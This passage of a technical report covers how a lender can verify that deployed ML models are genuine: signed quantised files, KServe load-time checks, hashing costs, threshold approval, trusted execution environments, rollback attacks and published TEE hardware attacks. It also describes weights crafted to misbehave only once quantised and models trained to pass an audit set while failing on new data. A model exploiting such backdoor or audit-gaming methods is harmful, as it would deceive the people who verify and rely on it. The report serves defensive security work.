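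The figure of 0 out of 198 reflects poor record-keeping, and most of these files may well be genuine. A verifier could reproduce at least three of the files by guessing the missing settings. Calibration data is harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's calibration file from the stated source text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and sign its hash.

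An organisation that quantises its own models can avoid most of this by testing, approving and signing the quantised file. It should do so even if it trusts its conversion software, because an attacker can craft weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. Correct conversion still triggers the bad behaviour, so only tests on the quantised file can reveal it.

### Checking when the model loads

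Even a complete signature gives no protection unless the program that loads the model checks it. Kliukovkin studied this in KServe, an open-source platform that serves models on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes can check a request against the organisation's rules before starting a program, a stage called admission. Many companies already verify the signatures of their ordinary software at this stage.

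KServe has four ways to deliver a model. In two of them, Kubernetes fetches the model packaged like ordinary software, from an address that can contain its hash, so a check at admission can cover the bytes that arrive. In the other two, a KServe program downloads the model after admission, either as a package of this kind or as loose files from cloud storage or Hugging Face. A check at admission then covers only the address, and the content there can change before the download. According to Kliukovkin, downloading loose files is the prevailing practice, and KServe accepts whatever the storage service returns.

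He has proposed that the download program itself compare the files with an expected hash or check an OpenSSF signature. KServe's community was still reviewing the proposal when he published. He wrote the proposal and two of the four delivery methods, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the code and data behind his measurements are public.

The proposed system refuses to start a model if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. An attacker who controls storage can delete a signature, so a system that accepted unsigned models would offer no protection. A "warn" mode starts the model anyway and reports the problem, but Kliukovkin intends it only for a limited period while an organisation signs its existing models.

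Files can also change between the check and their use. In KServe, the download program checks the files once and puts them in a folder that other programs in the same group may be able to write to. If only the model server crashes and restarts, it reads the folder again without a new check. The lender's deployment system can reduce this risk by copying the files into memory, then hashing and loading that copy, as it would against an attack through MLflow's temporary folders. If it keeps verified models for reuse, it should store them under their hashes, because the content at an address can change.

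### What hashing costs for large models

Kliukovkin compared a plain download with two ways of hashing, using a rented eight-processor machine and files the size of large language models.

| Size of model | Download only | Hash during the download | Hash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

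Hashing the 140 GB file during the download added no measurable time. Hashing it afterwards added almost 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. The slow disk helps explain the first result. The download ran at about 63 megabytes a second, far slower than one processor core can hash. On much faster storage, hashing could become the slowest step. Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check itself. The time it takes doesn't grow with the size of the model, but with Sigstore it may include network calls.

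Some large installations copy weights directly from storage to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, so the main processor never handles them. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) therefore moved the hashing to the GPU in *Sentry*. They wanted a check with low enough overhead to run before every use, and cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

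GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry's fastest GPU design was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU across the models and hash functions tested. The smaller gains came with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions. The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage, because the CPU software hashed the data sequentially on a 64-core processor. GPT2-XL is also small by current standards, and a 140 GB model would have to be spread over several of the 48 GB GPUs used in the test.

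Sentry hashes the weights after they are loaded into the GPU's memory, and a malicious pickle file would already have run its instructions by then. The lender would need a file format that can't carry code, or a check of the file before it is loaded. Sentry's model hash also covers only the weights, so the templates and scripts need a separate signature.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar method for Intel's GPUs and for models over 100 GB. They estimate that the main processor needs several minutes to hash 100 GB, and 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 variants of 50 GB each. These estimates are inconsistent, because at three minutes per 100 GB the variants would take 250 hours. By either estimate, hashing time is a concern for companies with thousands of large models. A credit-scoring model of a few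 hundred megabytes takes a second or so to hash.

### Objections from the people who run the system

The engineers on duty will object that rejecting unverified models can cause an outage. If a signing program fails and the timestamp expires, the lender could have no scores at 2:00 a.m. An attacker can cause the same failure by deleting a signature, which Kliukovkin accepts as a consequence of refusing unverified models. The lender can reduce the disruption by keeping a verified copy of the current model on the scoring machine and raising an alarm when the timestamp has twelve hours left. The release list can also name a fallback version in advance, which the engineer on duty may select without a new signature. An attacker who can make that selection can only switch to a model that the reviewers currently accept.

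A switch that turns verification off would be simpler, but anyone who could reach it would again be able to make all four changes. If the lender keeps one, it should require two people to use it and hold that night's decisions until the reviewers have checked the model.

Small organisations may have no one to manage keys. Sigstore removes most of that work, but its public log records who signed and when, so a competitor could work out how often the lender releases models. OpenSSF's format also works with a private Sigstore installation or the company's own certificates. Either choice avoids the disclosure but gives the lender another service to run.

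A lender that turns verification on has to sign the versions already in its registry. The reviewers should compare each version the lender still needs with the original test reports and meeting notes before signing it, and leave the rest unsigned. With one champion and a fallback or two, this takes an afternoon. A script that signed everything tagged "approved" would be quicker, but if somebody had falsified version 13's tag in May, the script would give the false approval a genuine signature.

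Developers will also complain that correcting a spelling mistake in a template requires a new signature. Arif and colleagues considered a check that ignores differences in spacing. They warn that a loose rule may let through edits that change the program's behaviour, while a strict one blocks harmless changes. The exact rule is easier for the lender to defend. The release process can request the new signature automatically once a second person has read the edit, so a correction takes minutes.

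## What if the attacker controls the approver or the signing server?

A signed release list stops even someone who rewrites every row of the registry from choosing which model the lender runs, but it doesn't stop someone who can produce one valid signature. Suppose the lender lets a release engineer sign release lists, and she signs number 58 with the flawed version 9 as champion. The signature is genuine, the serial number is higher than 57 and the files match the manifest, so the nightly job loads version 9. The same thing happens if an intruder gets into the signing server and uses it to sign the list. A public log of signatures would expose the entry, but perhaps only after the lender had scored the night's applications.

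### Keys that a thief can't copy

If the signing key is a file on a server, an intruder can copy it and sign release lists from anywhere for as long as the deployment system accepts the key. A hardware security module prevents this by creating the private key inside the device and never exporting it. A program sends the module a hash and gets back a signature. Smart cards and USB tokens do the same for one person.

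These devices prevent theft of the signing key but not its misuse. An intruder on the signing server can send hashes to the module just as the legitimate program does, and the module will sign them. When the lender removes the intruder, the new signatures stop, but the intruder may already have had the module sign future release lists with increasing serial numbers. The lender therefore has to replace the key after an intrusion, even though nobody stole it.

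A reviewer's token has a similar weakness. Malicious software on her laptop can show her version 14 while it sends the token a release list that names version 13. When she presses the button, she signs a list she has never seen. She can avoid this by checking the version and hash on a second device, such as a phone, that shows exactly what the token will sign.

### Two approvers out of three

The deployment system's policy can list three reviewers' public keys and demand valid signatures from any two of them. This is threshold approval. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of controlling any one reviewer in a year, through bribery, a stolen token or malicious software, and that the three risks are independent. The attacker needs exactly two reviewers or all three, so the probability of a false approval is

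P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.02, this gives 3 × 0.0004 × 0.98 + 0.000008 = 0.001184, or about 0.0012. A lender with one approver would face a risk of 0.02, about 17 times as high. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to 0.000008, but any one reviewer could then block every release by refusing to sign, and releases would stall while any reviewer was on holiday. The probability that an attacker controls at least one of the three is 0.059.

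The figure of 0.02 is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence matters more. Suppose one administrator manages all three reviewers' laptops. Each reviewer's total risk is still 0.02, but half of it now comes from the administrator, who can compromise all three at once. The remaining risk for each reviewer is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101, so the probability of a false approval becomes

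0.01 + 0.99 × 3 × 0.0101² ≈ 0.0103

That is nearly nine times the independent figure. Adding reviewers hardly helps if the same administrator manages all their laptops, because even requiring five signatures out of five would leave a risk of 0.01.

A flaw in a token that all three reviewers use would have the same effect, and so would a shared login service. If the reviewers sign through Sigstore with their company accounts, whoever administers those accounts can log in as any two of them. The lender can reduce these shared weaknesses by buying tokens from different makers and choosing one reviewer from outside the company, whose laptop the lender's staff don't manage.

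The deployment system should also check the two signatures itself. If a signing server instead collects two approvals and then signs with a single key, an intruder on that server can sign without the approvals, as with the software-enforced approval discussed earlier. Alternatively, the lender can use a threshold signature scheme, which splits one private key into shares so that any two holders can sign together and no machine ever has the whole key.

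### Honest approvers and misleading evidence

Three honest reviewers can approve a bad model if they all rely on the same test report, even an accurate one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this against some of the strongest methods for certifying a model.

These methods let a company prove a claim about a secret model to an auditor, for example that the model is at least 95% accurate on the auditor's dataset. The company first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model without revealing it, so the company can't swap in another model later. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the claim is true and reveals nothing else.

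The weak point is the dataset. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. If the insurer has seen the audit data in advance, it can construct training data that teaches the model to answer those cases correctly and deny nearly all other claims. It then trains the model honestly on that data, so every proof is valid. In one experiment, a model passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on new data of the same kind. The attacks on accuracy and fairness worked even when the company knew only a small part of the audit data, and a standard statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the forgery.

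Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. They don't claim to have broken the cryptography, and in several cases their judgement rests on the use of public datasets that the scheme's designers had in mind. They propose testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training data.

At the lender, a data scientist who knows the test set could build a version 14 that does very well on the test and still approves the fraud ring's applications. The test program would sign accurate figures, and the reviewers would have no reason to refuse. The lender should therefore record the manifest's hash before drawing the test cases from loans that the developers have never seen. It should use new cases for each test, because developers learn something from every result. Finding new cases is hard for a lender that retrains every month or two, since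 it takes months to find out whether a borrower repays. It could set aside a random sample of past loans that only the test team can read, and use a new part of the sample for each release.

### A signing program that its administrator can't change

Reviewers won't want to sign the daily timestamp by hand, so some signing has to be automatic. Normally, whoever administers the signing server can change the signing program or read its key from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to prevent both. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks the machine's other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.

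The lender also needs a way to know that the right program is running before it hands over the key. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, a design for running protected programs on Kubernetes, describe how this works:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it is loading, from the firmware up. This hash is the measurement.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement. Certificates link the signing key to the manufacturer. The program can add a value of its own to the report, such as a public key it has just created.
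3. A verifier on another machine checks the certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. Checking a report from a distance in this way is remote attestation.
4. If everything matches, a key service sends the secret in a form that only the measured program can read.

The lender's signing program might accept a new release list only if two reviewers have signed it, and then sign the snapshot and timestamp for it. An administrator who removed the signature check would change the program's measurement, and the key service would refuse to send the key. The administrator could still switch the machine off, because a TEE protects secrecy and integrity but not availability, as Asad and colleagues acknowledge.

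The lender could also put the whole registry server in a TEE. That would stop somebody who controls the underlying machine from altering the server's answers in memory, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who exploited a flaw in MLflow, because the flaw would be inside the TEE too. Asad and colleagues exclude such bugs from their threat model. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, points out that attestation identifies the loaded code but doesn't show that the code is correct. The processor takes the measurement at launch, so a server compromised later would still pass attestation. A signing program of a few hundred lines is a much better candidate for a TEE than a large web server, because two people can read it in an afternoon.

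### Atlas

Atlas, Intel's design for recording how models are made, applies attestation to every stage of a model's life. Spoczynski and colleagues designed it for models that several organisations build together. Artefact producers own the datasets and models, computing providers run the training and testing, and hubs store and distribute the results. A transparency service keeps the evidence, and verifiers, who may be customers or regulators, check it on behalf of the people who use the model.

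Atlas assumes that producers, computing providers and hubs may cheat, alone or together. A provider might poison the training data, a hub might present a model with another model's signature, and a producer might hide a dataset it used. The attacker succeeds if the transparency service issues a genuine signature for a tampered model. Atlas also assumes that the transparency service, the verifiers and the users are trustworthy, that the hardware works, and that everyone manages their keys properly. It does not cover physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, or attacks through queries to the finished model.

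Each stage runs in a TEE, and a client program runs alongside the stage. The client hashes every input and has the verification service check it. When the stage ends, the client signs a record with a key created inside the TEE. The record contains the hashes of the inputs and outputs, the measurements of the software, and the hash of the earlier record behind each verified input. For the lender's version 12, the testing record would contain the hash of the training record, which would contain the hash of the data-preparation record. Spoczynski and colleagues call these linked records a provenance chain, which exposes a rewritten record in the same way as a hash chain.

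The transparency service stores the records in an append-only Merkle tree, along with the known good hashes of artefacts and software, which the design calls golden values. A verifier first confirms the signatures and compares the artefact with its golden value. It then checks that the software ran as expected, and finally follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, a platform for running machine-learning jobs. It uses Intel TDX for attestation and a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, for storage. The records follow C2PA, a standard publishers first adopted to trace where photographs came from. Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype on two jobs, which adapted the language model BERT and a search-ranking model to new tasks. Training overhead stayed below 8% and came mostly from creating the records. Verification time grew in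 proportion to model size, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half.

The Atlas paper calls these measurements preliminary. It argues that the design counters the threats but doesn't report any attempt to attack it. In an important departure from the design, the prototype runs the verification code in the client program for convenience. That program runs on the computing provider's system, and the provider is one of the parties that may cheat. A lender that adopted Atlas should run the checks on its own scoring machine.

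Atlas would detect change C if the attacker pointed version 12 at a substitute file, because no chain would lead to that file. Versions 13 and 9 would both have complete, genuine chains, but a chain shows how a model was made and tested, so the lender would still need a signed release list to know which model its reviewers want in service. Atlas also relies on the golden values being correct, so anyone who can change them has much the same power as someone who can edit the registry.

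### PALÆMON and its policy boards

PALÆMON, a service that releases keys and other secrets to attested programs, addresses this question of who may change the list. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, built it for companies that had to work together without trusting each other. One company had written a machine-learning program, and another wanted to use it to train models on private data in a rented cloud. The first company had to be kept from seeing the data or the models, the second from reading the program's code or running it more often than agreed, and the cloud's administrators from accessing any of it.

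Each application has a policy that lists the measurements PALÆMON accepts, the machines the application may run on, and the secrets it may receive. A policy can also name a board. Before anyone reads or changes the policy, PALÆMON requests approval from the board members and counts their votes. A member may be a person who logs in with two factors, or a program that examines the new code. The policy can give some members a veto.

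Gregor and colleagues assume that at most f of the n board members are dishonest or careless at any time. If a change needs f + 1 approvals, at least one of them comes from an honest member. The honest members must also be able to approve a change without the others, which requires n − f to be at least f + 1. A board of three with one bad member meets both conditions when it requires two approvals. They report that in practice the parties to a contract usually require everyone's approval, so that each can veto a change. Like the independence assumption above, the assumption about f fails if one administrator controls several members' accounts.

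An untrusted company can run PALÆMON, because PALÆMON runs in an SGX enclave (a protected area) and has no settings that would weaken its protection. Clients attest it before they send it secrets. The lender could store its timestamp key there under a policy that names the signing program's measurement, with the head of model risk, a compliance officer and a release engineer as the board. The release engineer couldn't then give the key to a modified program on her own. This would add little delay at run time. In tests from 2020, attesting a program through PALÆMON took about 15 milliseconds, against 280 or more through Intel's own service.

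### Putting back old state

A program in a TEE has to use an ordinary disk to store any data it needs after a restart. It can encrypt the file so that the machine's administrator can't read or edit it, but the administrator can still copy the file and put the copy back later. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann et al., 2026) describes this attack on a system that adds random noise to its results to protect the people in a health study. By restoring the old state repeatedly, an attacker gets the same result with new noise each time and can average the noise away.

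Suppose the lender's signing program stores the serial number of the latest release list in a file. An administrator copies the file when the number is 41 and restores it when the number is 57. The program restarts with the correct measurement, so it receives its key and signs a fresh timestamp that identifies list 41 as the newest. That list has version 9 as champion. The existing scoring machine still rejects the old list, but a newly installed one would load version 9, because it relies on an expiry check that the fresh timestamp passes.

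The usual countermeasure is a hardware counter that can only go up. SGX's counters allow at most 20 increments a second and wear out with use, so Gregor and colleagues designed PALÆMON to use its counter only when it starts. It compares the counter with a number in its database, stops if they differ, and otherwise adds one to the counter. It adds one to the database's number only when it shuts down properly. The number is therefore too low if PALÆMON starts from an old copy of the database or while another instance is running, and the new instance stops. A crash also leaves the number too low, so PALÆMON won't restart by itself after a power cut, and users need a second instance to take over.

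Other designs store the counter in a separate security chip or spread it over several machines. A lender whose log already has witnesses could instead have the program fetch the latest checkpoint they had confirmed and refuse to sign if its own records were older.

Kirschte and colleagues found that an earlier defence, ElephantDP, limited only the release of results, so an attacker could still repeat the calculation from old state and learn from how long it took. The researchers' own design limits the calculation itself. A signing program should likewise check its state before it uses its key.

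### Attacks on the processors

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of TEEs on server processors since 2025. The table lists five of these attacks.

| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Brief physical access | Can corrupt or replay protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Forged Intel reports; signing keys taken from an AMD protected virtual machine |
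| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Can disrupt programs inside AMD protected virtual machines |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's software | Access to protected memory and forged reports on AMD |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version on AMD's EPYC Milan |

The two physical attacks place a small device between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that they work because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an observer can recognise recurring values. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the Battering RAM device, says it costs less than 50 euros. It works on DDR4 systems, according to The Hacker News (2025), and TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5.

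Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had Intel's fully trusted status. With it they could sign a report for any program, on any machine. They also took signing keys from a standard cryptographic library inside an AMD protected virtual machine, which is what the lender would be using a TEE to prevent. They spent under $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

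The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and rules out mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that secure enclaves are meant to protect against attackers with physical access. The manufacturers documented the exclusion, but many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine.

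An attacker can forge a report without physical access to the lender's own server. They can buy another server, extract its attestation key, and use it to sign a report containing the measurement of the lender's signing program. The key service would then send the lender's key to the attacker's machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that a report does not include the machine's location.

The lender can respond by accepting reports only from listed processors, as PALÆMON's policies already allowed in 2020. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, which the verifier compares with the identifier in the attestation evidence. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. It works even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. Intel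 has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use attestation keys that identify them. All of these schemes rely on the listed machines being physically secure.

Software attacks don't require physical access to the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. AMD had designed the keys so that a machine with old, flawed firmware couldn't pass for an updated one. An attacker with the secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a rule that accepts only the latest firmware gives no protection on these processors. Most of the repairs they propose would change code or circuits that AMD sets permanently at manufacture. The lender's safest course is to leave Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, off its list.

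Fabricked, an attack disclosed by researchers at ETH Zurich, succeeds every time, according to Tom's Hardware. Updates can repair some of the other flaws. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw in five generations of AMD processors. AMD rated it as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025. AMD released some fixes for two further flaws, Mior and Skyfall, in August 2026 but planned to give server makers the rest only in November and December, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Hacker News also reported an attack called DDRop on both Intel's and AMD's technology on 14 September. A lender that uses a TEE should expect to update it several times a year and plan for the weeks when no update exists.

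How much these attacks matter to the lender depends on where the signing server is. The attacks require physical access and control of the host's software. In a public cloud, the lender's own database and cloud administrators have neither, so the TEE still protects well against them, provided the key service accepts only the cloud company's processors. It protects less well against the cloud company's staff. In the lender's own server room, an administrator may have both the host's password and the key to the room, so the TEE adds much less protection.

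### Who approves the code

Every update to the signing program changes its measurement, so somebody has to add the new value to the approved list. If the release engineer can do this alone, she can approve a program that signs without counting signatures, and that program will pass attestation. PALÆMON gives the decision to the board. The program that certifies PALÆMON's own new versions has the accepted measurements built into its code. Changing them changes that program's measurement too, and another board has to approve the change.

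Removing old measurements is as important as adding new ones. If the lender fixes a flaw in its signing program but leaves the old version's measurement on the list, an attacker who controls the machine can start that version and exploit the flaw. PALÆMON lets one policy import the list from another, so when a supplier withdraws an unsafe version, its customers' policies automatically stop accepting it.

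Board members can't tell what a program does from its measurement. They have to read the source code, build the program themselves and check that they get the same measurement, or trust somebody who has. A missing build setting can easily prevent an exact match, as with the GGUF files discussed earlier, though a small signing program with fixed build tools is far easier to reproduce than a quantised model.

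If the same three reviewers approve both the models and the signing program's code, any two of them together can put any model into service, and the TEE protects the lender only from everybody else. If a different board approved the code, perhaps the compliance officer, a developer from another team and an outside auditor, the lender could build limits into the signing program that the reviewers couldn't remove, such as refusing any version that the lender has permanently withdrawn. Two corrupt reviewers could still approve a bad model that those limits didn't block.
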